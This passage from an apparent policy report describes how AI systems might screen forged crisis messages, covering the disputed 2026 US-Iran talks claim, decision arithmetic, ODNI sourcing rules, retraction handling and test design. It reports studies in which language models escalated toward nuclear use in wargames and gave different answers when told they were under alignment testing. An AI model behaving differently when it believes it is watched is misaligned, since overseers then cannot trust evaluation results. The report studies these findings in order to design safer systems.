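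Software can compare thousands of texts and posting times in seconds, so an AI system is well suited to grouping reports by origin. But it can't detect that one diplomat told another about a report in conversation, so a person may have to ask. If nobody can find a report's origin, the system should record the origin as unknown instead of counting the report as independent.

### President Trump's claim of talks with Iran

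An analyst should check a denial in the same way as the original statement. A forger can fabricate a denial. A real one may come from an official who doesn't know the facts, or from a government that would deny the claim even if it were true. It may also deny something slightly different from what the original statement claimed.

Trump had threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants unless it opened the Strait of Hormuz by 23 March 2026, in the fourth week of the war. A little after 7 a.m. in Washington that day, he posted on Truth Social that the United States and Iran had held "very good and productive conversations" over the previous two days, and that he was postponing strikes on Iranian energy sites for five days. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which had been down about 1%, rose by as much as 2.6%, according to Quartz (2026). About 30 minutes after the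 post, Iran's foreign ministry denied Trump's claim of talks.

Nobody doubted that the statement was Trump's. He repeated it to reporters and said his side had spoken to a "top person" in Iran, whom he would not name for fear of getting them killed. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, replied that "no negotiations have been held with the US" and accused Trump of trying to manipulate markets (DW's *Iran war* (2026)).

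The two accounts overlapped more than the headlines suggested. CFR's *U.S. and Iran Make Indirect Contact on Potential Talks* (2026) noted that Iran's foreign ministry also said "friendly states" had delivered messages about an American request for talks. Three days after Trump's post, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, wrote that "indirect talks" were taking place through messages that Pakistan relayed (Michigan Public's *Pakistan confirms it's relaying messages between the U.S. and Iran* (2026)). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged that messages had been passed but said they were not negotiations.

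*Trump claimed talks happened. Iran denied them* (Baab, 2026) relies on a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction of the contacts, which found that Egyptian intelligence had opened a channel to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and proposed a five-day pause, but that American and Iranian officials had not spoken directly. Baab concludes that Trump lied. The reporting is good evidence against direct talks, but Trump's post did not say the "conversations" were direct, and he could have heard about the mediators' messages and exaggerated them.

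An AI system should split the statement into claims that it can check separately:

| Claim | Evidence in the days that followed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trump made the statement | He posted it and repeated it in person | Authentic |
| Messages passed between the two sides | Iran's foreign ministry and Pakistan's foreign minister both said so | Well supported |
| American and Iranian officials spoke directly | Trump said so, Iran denied it, and the *Journal* found no direct contact | Doubtful |
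| The two sides were close to a deal | Mediators were sceptical, and Iran rejected an American plan two days later | Very doubtful |
| The United States would postpone the strikes | Trump announced the order himself | Observers could watch the power plants |

Iran's denial did not address the last claim, which was probably the most urgent one for other governments. Quartz suggests that traders, too, were responding more to the withdrawn threat than to any belief in the talks.

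Iran's admission that messages had passed is especially useful because it weakened its own denial. Dar knew firsthand about Pakistan's part, though he had an interest in presenting Pakistan as a successful mediator. Reports that repeated the *Journal*'s reconstruction added no further confirmation.

The flat denials were weaker evidence because Iran had reasons to deny even real talks. Mojtaba Khamenei, the new supreme leader, had lost close relatives in the attacks, and Baab argues that negotiating with the Americans would have looked like surrender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran would deny talks 90% of the time if they had happened and 99% of the time if they hadn't. Its denial would then lower the probability that talks had happened only from 50% to 48%. Trump's assertion was similarly weak evidence because he wanted to calm the markets.

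An official may not know about every contact either. If the channel ran from Egyptian intelligence to the Revolutionary Guards, the speaker of parliament might have denied it sincerely. Araghchi's accounts also need careful dating. In one post he wrote that his last contact with the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, was before the war (The New Arab's *Araghchi says his last contact with US envoy Witkoff was before war*). He told Al Jazeera that some wartime messages had come directly from Witkoff (The Standard's *Iran FM says not responded to US plan no negotiations*). Both can be true only if the direct messages came after the post.

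American and Iranian officials met in Islamabad in April for 21 hours of talks that ended without agreement (PBS's *Historic U.S. and Iran negotiations in Pakistan end without agreement* (2026)), but that doesn't show that anyone had talked directly in March. In August Trump again said that talks were under way, and Iran again denied that any were taking place or planned (AsiaOne's *Trump says talks with Iran under way but Tehran denies any planned* (2026)). An AI system should check each such dispute afresh, since hidden messages in March are only modest evidence of hidden messages in August.

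### Acting, ignoring or confirming

A leader who receives a threat can act on it, ignore it or try to confirm it first. The leader can compare these choices by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The values here are invented. Acting on a fake causes a loss of 100, and ignoring a genuine threat causes a loss of 60. Waiting for confirmation causes a loss of 5 if the threat is genuine, and the answer is wrong 5% of the time.

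| Choice | Loss if genuine (34%) | Loss if fabricated (66%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| Ignore | 60 | 0 | about 20 |
| Confirm, then follow the answer | 5 + 5% of 60 = 8 | 5% of 100 = 5 | about 6 |

Confirming is the best choice by a wide margin, and remains so until the penalty for waiting reaches about 47, nearly as high as the penalty for ignoring a genuine threat. At the original penalty of 5, confirming is best whenever the threat has between a 9% and a 92% chance of being genuine, so the leader does not need a precise probability before seeking confirmation.

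The calculation assumes that someone answers. If half of all calls went unanswered and the leader then ignored the threat, the expected loss from calling would be about 14, still less than the 20 from ignoring it at once.

The more likely a threat is to be genuine, the less time there is to confirm it. In the crisis version of the 2008 example, the probability that the threat was genuine was 84% after the caller ID. Acting at once then has an expected loss of 16, and confirming first is better only while the loss from delay is less than about 15.

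The message is a poor guide to how much time there is, because a forger may set a one-hour deadline to keep the recipient from calling back to confirm it. Analysts should estimate the risk of delay from evidence such as where the other side's forces are and how long a missile would take to arrive.

A single confirmation may be too weak if a mistake would be catastrophic. If acting on a fake causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, acting on one confirmation has an expected loss of about 36, which is worse than ignoring the threat. If the leader acts only after two independent confirmations that arrive within the same time, the expected loss falls to about 5. But it stays at 36 if the second official has merely asked the first.

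These numbers leave out a great deal, including the options governments have besides attacking or waiting. An AI system can do the arithmetic and show which assumptions change the result, but elected leaders and their officials have to decide how bad each outcome would be.

### Holding actions

A holding action is a reversible step that protects against a threat while staff check whether it is genuine. A government might move its leaders to a shelter, bring air-defence crews to their posts or tell a ship to stay outside disputed waters. If the threat proves false, the government can undo these steps within hours.

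Suppose an attack could come so soon that waiting for confirmation adds a loss of 50. Confirming without any protection then has an expected loss of about 21, slightly worse than ignoring the threat. If a holding action reduces the loss from waiting to 10, but adds a loss of 4 from disruption and risk whether or not the threat is genuine, the total expected loss falls to about 12. Confirming with the holding action remains better than ignoring the threat until the loss from the action itself reaches about 13.

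Much of the harm from such precautions depends on what the other side sees. Pakistan's armed air patrols after the hoax call could have looked to India like preparations for an attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a similar danger in November 1983, when Soviet officials took communications from a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, as a sign that the United States might be ready to launch a nuclear strike. The Soviet Union raised its readiness in response. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, but each side can clearly take the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

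Iranian commanders had reason to suspect that Trump's five-day postponement was cover for another attack. The United States had already struck Iran twice while diplomacy was under way, in June 2025 and February 2026, and more than 2,000 additional US Marines were on their way to the Middle East during the postponement.

Quiet and clearly defensive steps should therefore come first. When President Putin announced a "special duty regime" for Russia's nuclear forces in 2022, the United States postponed a missile test and left its nuclear alert level unchanged. If a government needs a visible alert, it can explain the alert to the other side through a trusted channel, as Armitage did on 11 September. For each option, an AI system can list who is likely to notice it, how they might misread it and how long it would take to reverse. It should also attach an expiry time, so that an alert raised over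 a forged message does not continue just because nobody remembered to end it.

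## Advising the decision-maker and correcting mistakes

While staff wait for the answer to a call-back, the leader needs a report that takes about a minute to read. An AI system can draft it from the log. The draft should give:

- what arrived, when and through which channel
- the probability that the message is genuine
- a separate judgement of what the message would mean if it is genuine
- what nobody has checked yet
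- when the next check is due, and how each possible answer would change the estimate
- which reversible steps are available, and who would notice them

Whether a threat is genuine and whether a government would carry it out need separate figures, because governments bluff.

### The American rules on probability and sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has binding rules for reports like this. The main one is a directive called ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI has since made technical amendments, which concern staff training and an ombuds who handles complaints about analysis. The directive gives analysts a fixed scale of probability terms. The right-hand column applies it to the invented figures for the 2008 call to President Zardari:

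| Term | Probability | Example from the 2008 call |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 3%, after the minister's office denies the call |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 14%, after the threat but before the caller ID |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 34%, after the caller ID matches |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 54%, after an official without direct knowledge confirms the call |
| Likely | 55–80% | 62%, after the threat, if ministers threaten more often in a crisis |
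| Very likely | 80–95% | 90%, after the minister's office confirms the call |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99%, after the same confirmation in the crisis version |

The terms are consistent but can mislead a reader who sees only the word. "Unlikely" is the correct term for 34%, yet a president who hears that a threat of war is unlikely to be genuine may stop worrying about a one-in-three chance. Allies also use different scales. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington but a "realistic possibility" on British intelligence's scale. An AI system should therefore print the number beside the term.

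ODNI's directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "high confidence that an attack is likely" can easily sound like "an attack is highly likely". The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so the system should give its reason each time it uses one of those terms.

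Analysts must also separate what a source reported from what they assume, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. In 2008 the important assumption was that a call showing a Delhi number came from the ministry. When a judgement changes, the new report must explain why. A system that lowers its estimate from 34% to 3% should include both figures in the update, along with the denial that caused the change.

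A companion directive, ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the most original source that contains the relevant information. If an embassy cable describes an audio clip of a general's supposed order, analysts would cite the clip. They must also describe whatever affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives and the possibility of deception. If a source may change or vanish, like a web post or a phone conversation, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

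In a crisis, ODNI lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with its sources within 30 days. A human analyst who is short of time may need that allowance, but an AI system that has logged each source on arrival can include the sources in its first report. Thirty days would also be far too late for a leader deciding whether to launch aircraft.

ICD 206 dates from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. A December 2024 supplement covers citing public and commercially available information, and MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that it also covers generative AI tools. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* carries a notice that the intelligence community's policies are under review, so these rules may change again.

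### Two reports on one call

The following reports are imaginary. Each could have reached Zardari soon after the call on 28 November 2008. The clock times, probabilities and checks under way are invented, while the caller's threat, the Delhi number and the Pakistani foreign minister's presence in Delhi come from published accounts. This is the bad report:

> India's foreign minister has told the president that India will attack. The call came from the ministry's official number, which confirms it. Given the Mumbai attack, we have high confidence that Indian military action is likely. We recommend putting the air force on full alert and moving troops from the Afghan border.

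This is the good one:

> As of 23:20, a threat of war made by telephone remains unconfirmed. At 23:05 a man calling himself Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, telephoned the president and threatened military action if Pakistan does not move against the people behind the Mumbai attack. This account comes from the duty officer's notes, and there is no recording. Nobody has established who was on the line. The screen showed a ministry number, but a caller can fake that. Our best estimate of the chance that the call is genuine is 34% (unlikely), with a range of 20% to 84%. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we don't know how often the minister makes such threats. If the call is genuine, we put the chance of an Indian attack in the next 24 hours at 25%. If it is a hoax, the chance is still about 5%, because the dispute over Mumbai is real. We have no reports that India is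 mobilising, though a missile strike would need little preparation. The foreign ministry is ringing Mukherjee's office on a number from our own directory, and an aide is ringing Foreign Minister Qureshi, who is in Delhi. A denial from Mukherjee's office would lower our estimate that the call is genuine to about 3%, and a confirmation would raise it to about 90%. We will update this report by 23:35, even if nobody has answered. Meanwhile, air-defence crews could go to their posts quietly and stand down within an hour. Armed air patrols would also be reversible, but India would probably see them and might take them for preparations to attack.

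The bad report says the minister made the call, although nobody has identified the caller. It presents a conditional threat as a plan and treats the caller ID as confirmation. It also recommends moving troops, which India would notice and which would take days to reverse.

The bad report's estimate of the danger is also much too high. Using the good report's figures, the overall chance of an attack is 34% of 25% plus 66% of 5%, or about 12%. The bad report called an attack "likely", which means at least 55%, because it assumed that the call was genuine and that the caller meant what he said.

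The good report is more than four times as long, and the extra reading time matters at 23:20. This is why ODNI requires the main message to come first. A president who reads only the heading still learns that the threat is unconfirmed.

Some leaders will want the system to tell them what to do. US intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations, and a decision-support AI has good reason to avoid them too while a message is unconfirmed. Listing possible steps still influences the choice, because the system decides which ones to include, so officials should write the list before a crisis and let the system select from it.

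### How readily models recommend force

A list written in advance also guards against a model's own preferences. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight countries in a simulated crisis. Each country chose from 27 possible actions each day for 14 days. All five models tended to escalate at first, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear war. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most.

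*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a harder game, played 21 times over a total of 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

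| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had built in random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

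No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), an earlier experiment, found less sensitivity to time when it asked GPT-4o-mini to score proposed invasions from 0 to 100. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23, but a closing window of opportunity rarely mattered. GPT-4o-mini is an older, smaller model, and it was answering single questions rather than trying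 to avoid defeat at the end of a long game.

Payne's models also played leaders who could win or lose, which may encourage aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an adviser's role by telling eight models that they were advisers and asking them to recommend one of several actions. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country being advised and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

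In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended threatening to use them much more often. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models. The average across models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

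The instability is more worrying for anyone who needs advice in a hurry. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. A minister who asked once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that the next run might contradict it. A system that makes recommendations should run each question several times and show how much the answers differ.

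Jensen and colleagues did not let the models ask for more information, the option that matters most for a suspect message. The models could threaten force, use it or refrain from escalating. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. A crisis system should always offer "confirm first" as a choice.

### What reduced escalation

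Small changes to settings and instructions greatly changed one model's behavior. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack, and averaged the results of ten games per condition.

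| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. A low setting makes the model favour its most probable answer. This made the games more alike, but the most probable answer can still be wrong. A model that mistook a forged threat for a real one would repeat the mistake more consistently at a low temperature.

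Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model from one neutral starting point, and even the calmest versions escalated over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the gentler advice may sometimes have been bad. The instruction about de-escalation is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort.

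None of these experiments was designed to test how models handle forged messages. The invasions and attacks in them were real within the story, and in Payne's games each announcement came from the actual opponent. The models had to judge whether the opponent was sincere, but never whether someone else had written the message. The results are a good reason to keep a model from choosing a government's response on its own, but they do not show how a model would react to a forged threat, or whether labeling the threat "unconfirmed" would restrain its response.

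### How far people follow a machine's advice

A human decision-maker is a weaker safeguard if they tend to accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with gauges they knew to be completely reliable. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3% of those problems. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

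A call-back, like the gauge in that experiment, is better evidence than the system's estimate. The students' behaviour suggests that some officials would trust a confident summary over a denial they already had. This evidence is limited, however, because the participants were students rather than ministers, and their mistakes in the laboratory had no real consequences.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In some conditions, participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. One short introduction to an AI tool could therefore leave a ministry's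 officials more trusting of it than before. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trained officials.

Trained soldiers have made a similar mistake with simpler automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. Faulty identification equipment and poor coordination also contributed.

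One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI advice and explanations with designs that made users decide first, wait, or ask for the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though users liked them less. In a crisis, the duty officer could spend 20 seconds writing down a rough estimate before opening the system's figure. If the two differ widely, the officer has a reason to look at the evidence behind both.

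### Recalling a fabricated statement

Even a careful report can spread a forgery, so the system needs a way to retract what it has reported. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency correctly issued a "fabrication notice" about an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories. But the warning did not stay attached to his claim, which reappeared that October in a major intelligence estimate and in February 2003 in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council.

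ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) replaced rules from 2005 and barred agencies from using the term "fabrication notice". A report that relies on a forged statement now needs a "substantive recall", which tells recipients that the agency has withdrawn the report over serious doubts about its accuracy, source or reasoning. The agency must send the notice to everyone who received the original, give the reason, explain what recipients should do and name a contact. Every other agency that used the report must then find its own products that depend on it and warn their readers.

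A separate technical standard, ODNI's *Revision Recall*, puts the main facts of a notice into a form that software can read, including the reason and the required action. An AI system could use such a notice to begin the correction within seconds. The work has six steps:

1. Stop using the statement in new summaries and recommendations.
2. Trace everything that came from it, including transcripts, translations, summaries, probability estimates and lists of options.
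3. Mark the original as fabricated and move it out of ordinary search results.
4. Mark or delete every copy in the system's stored memory and search index.
5. Recalculate the current assessments without it.
6. Notify every recipient, and record who has acknowledged the notice.

Staff can easily trace a fabricated statement if every summary lists the ID number of each message it drew on. Without those numbers, they have to search for similar wording and will miss some paraphrases. A minister may also have heard the claim in a conversation that the system never recorded, so staff should ask each recipient whom they told.

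Deleting the original file is not enough. Many systems cut documents into short passages, index them by meaning, and give the model the passages closest in meaning to a user's question. Those passages, and any summaries of them, remain in the index after the original is deleted. Some assistants also save notes between conversations. A note that reads "India threatened war on 28 November" would reintroduce the hoax weeks later with no indication of its source.

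Analysts should keep a marked copy of the forgery in a separate store. They may need it to recognise a second attempt by the same forger, and other governments may still be acting on the forgery, as Qatar's neighbours did in 2017. The mistake is harder to correct if developers have trained a model further on the forged text, because they have no dependable way to remove a single fact from a trained model. Developers should therefore keep unverified crisis messages out of training data.

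The system should recalculate because a forgery can distort its judgements about other evidence. Suppose a forged ministry document announced an attack, and the system then lowered its trust in a journalist who reported quiet barracks. Once staff expose the document, the system should restore that trust. It should also recheck reports that seemed plausible only because they agreed with the forgery.

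### Why people keep using a retracted claim

People can remember a correction and still reason from the claim it corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, asked participants to read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message attributed the fire to cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the paint when explaining details such as the thick smoke. They mentioned it much less often when the correction pointed to another cause, such as arson.

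Warnings only partly prevent people from relying on retracted information. In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang told some participants in detail how such information can continue to affect their reasoning. Those participants relied on it less. Adding an alternative explanation reduced their reliance further but did not eliminate it.

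Attitudes to the source also matter, as Lewandowsky and colleagues (2005) found in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*. They asked people in the United States, Germany and Australia about reports from the 2003 Iraq war, some of which the media had retracted. Germans and Australians tended to disbelieve the reports they knew had been retracted, while Americans often went on believing them. The researchers linked the difference to suspicion about the official reasons for the war, which was more common in Germany and Australia.

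This research may help explain why President Zardari rejected Mukherjee's denial, which left the Delhi number unexplained. The suggestion that someone had faked the number came from the government he suspected, so a demonstration by Pakistan's own technicians might have been more persuasive. A recall notice should deal with the evidence that made the fake convincing:

> Substantive recall: unconfirmed telephone threat of war, 28 November, 23:20
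>
> An impostor made the call. India's foreign minister and a second official with direct knowledge have separately denied it, and we now put the probability that it was genuine below 1%, down from 34%. The Delhi number is not evidence for the threat, because a caller can choose the number displayed. Stand down any forces that went on alert because of this call, unless another report justifies the alert. Pass this recall to anyone you told about the threat. Contact the duty officer with questions.

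Language models can also repeat retracted claims. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to assess 217 academic studies that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. None of its 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. When asked whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

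GPT-4o-mini was a small model answering from its training data, so a current model that searches for retractions would probably do better. A crisis system would also receive the recall notice directly, but repeated copies of the forgery could still influence it more than a single notice. The safest arrangement is to attach the notice to every stored copy, so the model cannot retrieve the claim without the correction.

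## Testing the system before a crisis

A ministry can test before a crisis whether its AI system asks for a call-back, keeps caveats in its summaries and stops using a retracted claim. The test requires a copy of the system cut off from real users, a set of invented official statements, and a team that plays the outside world and answers the system's requests for confirmation.

### Twelve versions of one statement

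The test team writes 50 statements, such as an announcement that a government will close its airspace at midnight, and makes twelve versions of each. The wording never changes. The team varies the evidence about the channel, the background information and whether the named office sent the statement:

| What the system sees about the channel | Genuine version | Fabricated version |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated: the signature is valid | The ministry signed it | A thief signed it with the ministry's key |
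| Unverified: nobody has checked the caller | The minister rang from a borrowed phone | A stranger rang, posing as the minister |
| Compromised: someone recently broke into the account | The ministry posted it after regaining control | The intruder posted it |

Each of these six situations has an expected and a surprising version. For an airspace closure, the background file in the expected version shows that the government has been threatening all week to close its airspace. In the surprising version, the file shows that the government promised the day before to keep it open. The full test has 600 statements, half of them fabricated.

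Matched wording prevents the system from passing just by recognising a careless forger's style. It also means that no system could tell a genuine statement from its fabricated version on arrival. The team should therefore score the first response on whether the system gives a sensible probability and asks for confirmation, and the final response on whether it used the answer correctly.

The test must include surprising statements that are genuine, because if every surprising statement were fake, a system could get full marks by disbelieving anything unexpected. In this test, that system would reject half of the genuine statements.

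The team can base test scenarios on past events. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage* (Kumleben and Woolley) notes that the governor took 15 minutes to get into his Twitter account and that the alert was not fully retracted for 38 minutes. A system should rate such an alert as authentic but still look for other evidence of a missile. The paper also mentions reports of fake text and Facebook messages ordering US forces in Korea to evacuate. The team should change the names and details of famous cases, because a model's training data may include how they ended.

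### Copies, a wrong confirmation and a late denial

The team then adds complications to some of the fabricated statements:

- Repeated copies: the system receives one fake ten times, sometimes paraphrased. Its estimate should stay about the same as for a single copy. Real copies vary too. In the coverage of the fake Marcos order that Zagrusvon collected, one outlet had the president refusing to "compromise even a single individual", while another quoted him on "the lives of our countrymen".
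- A mistaken confirmation: an official with no direct knowledge says that the fake is genuine. Ten minutes later, the minister's private secretary, who was with the minister all day, denies it. The system should ask how each of them knows and give the denial more weight.
- A late correction: the denial arrives after the system has sent out its summary. The delay could be 38 minutes in some runs and three days in others, roughly the time the Philippine government took to deny the Marcos audio.

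To check whether a late correction has reached every part of the system, the team can put a unique invented detail in each fake statement, such as the name of a nonexistent bridge. If that name appears in a briefing a week after the fake is recalled, some part of the system still contains the fake.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False acceptance | Share of fabricated statements that the system reports as genuine |
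| False rejection | Share of genuine statements that it reports as fabricated |
| Calibration | How closely its stated probabilities match the share of statements that prove genuine |
| Time to request confirmation | Time from the statement's arrival to the request for a call-back |
| Premature irreversible advice | Share of cases in which it recommends a step nobody can undo before anyone has confirmed the statement |
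| Completeness of correction | Share of the summaries, estimates and saved notes based on a fake that it withdraws or marks after the recall |

A system could avoid every false acceptance and false rejection by always answering "unresolved". The team should therefore also count how often the system still answers "unresolved" after a well-placed official has confirmed or denied the statement. A system could also score well by asking for a call-back on everything, including routine holiday notices, so the team should count unnecessary requests too.

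Suppose the system gives 100 statements a 90% chance of being genuine, and 70 of them are. It is overconfident, and this worsens its Brier score. To calculate the score, the team subtracts the outcome (1 for genuine, 0 for fabricated) from the stated probability for each statement, squares the result, and averages the squares. A lower score is better. Here the score is 0.25, the same as if the system had given every statement a 50% chance. If it had given every statement a 70% chance, the score would have been 0.21.

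Half of the test statements are fake, a much higher share than most ministries receive. A system that sensibly treats fakes as rare would therefore seem too trusting in the test. The team can correct for this by giving genuine statements more weight when it calculates calibration.

### Why most flags may be false alarms

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 official statements reaching a ministry are fabricated, and the system flags 90% of fakes and 2% of genuine statements. In 10,000 statements, it would flag 45 of the 50 fakes and 199 of the 9,950 genuine ones. Only 45 of the 244 flags, or about 18%, would be right.

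The same system would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine statements, because 98% of its flags would be right. If fakes rose to 10% of statements during a crisis, 83% of its flags would be right. The ministry should therefore recalculate this percentage using its own estimate of how common fakes are.

A flag that is right 18% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance that a statement is fake from 0.5% to 18%. That easily justifies a phone call to verify the statement, but a system that automatically hid flagged statements would hide more than four genuine ones for every fake.

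### What 300 successes prove

If the system accepts none of the 300 fabricated statements, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent trials without a mistake, so by the usual 95% standard, the test rules out only failure rates above about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, provided none of them fail. To lower it to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

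The 300 fakes in this test are not fully independent, because they use only 50 different texts. If the wording determines whether the system makes a mistake, they count as closer to 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%. Running the same statement 100 times shows how consistent the system is, but gives little evidence about how it handles other statements.

The test has 50 examples of each kind of fake, such as a surprising statement signed with a stolen key, so the limit for each kind is also about 6%. A ministry that worries most about stolen keys should write more examples that use them.

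### Models that know they are being tested

These calculations assume that the system behaves the same in a test as in a crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that one sentence about testing changed the answers of all 20 models in the study.

Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Five factors could each be low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. Every model answered each scenario ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start, for a total of 12,800 answers.

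Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the sentence was present. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest drop, 5.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest, from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors mattered most. This table shows how far the score moved when each factor went from low to high, in standard deviations and ignoring direction:

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
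|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but with the sentence, civilian victims were the largest factor for 12. The change came mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. The small rise in the influence of civilian victims could be due to chance.

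The experiment does not show that the models were hiding their real preferences. The added sentence mentions human values as well as testing, so the models may have taken it as a hint about what sort of answer to give. The version without the sentence was still an obvious questionnaire, with forecasts marked "low" or "high", which real leaders do not receive. Nobody knows which set of answers is closer to how these models would behave in a crisis, and none of the scenarios involved a forged message.

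Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. This is compatible with Chupilkin's result, because a model told what a test measures has more to respond to than one that only suspects it is being tested. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

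A ministry should run part of its test twice, once with the word "test" in the instructions and once with the instructions used in daily work. If the system asks for confirmation in 95% of cases with that word and 70% without it, the ministry should plan for 70% or worse.

Unlabelled fakes are dangerous if they get outside the test. The employee who sent the Hawaii alert said afterwards that he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The test copy should have no way to send messages to real users, and staff should see an exercise marking on every item, with the marking left out of the model's input.

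### New versions, other languages and forgers who adapt

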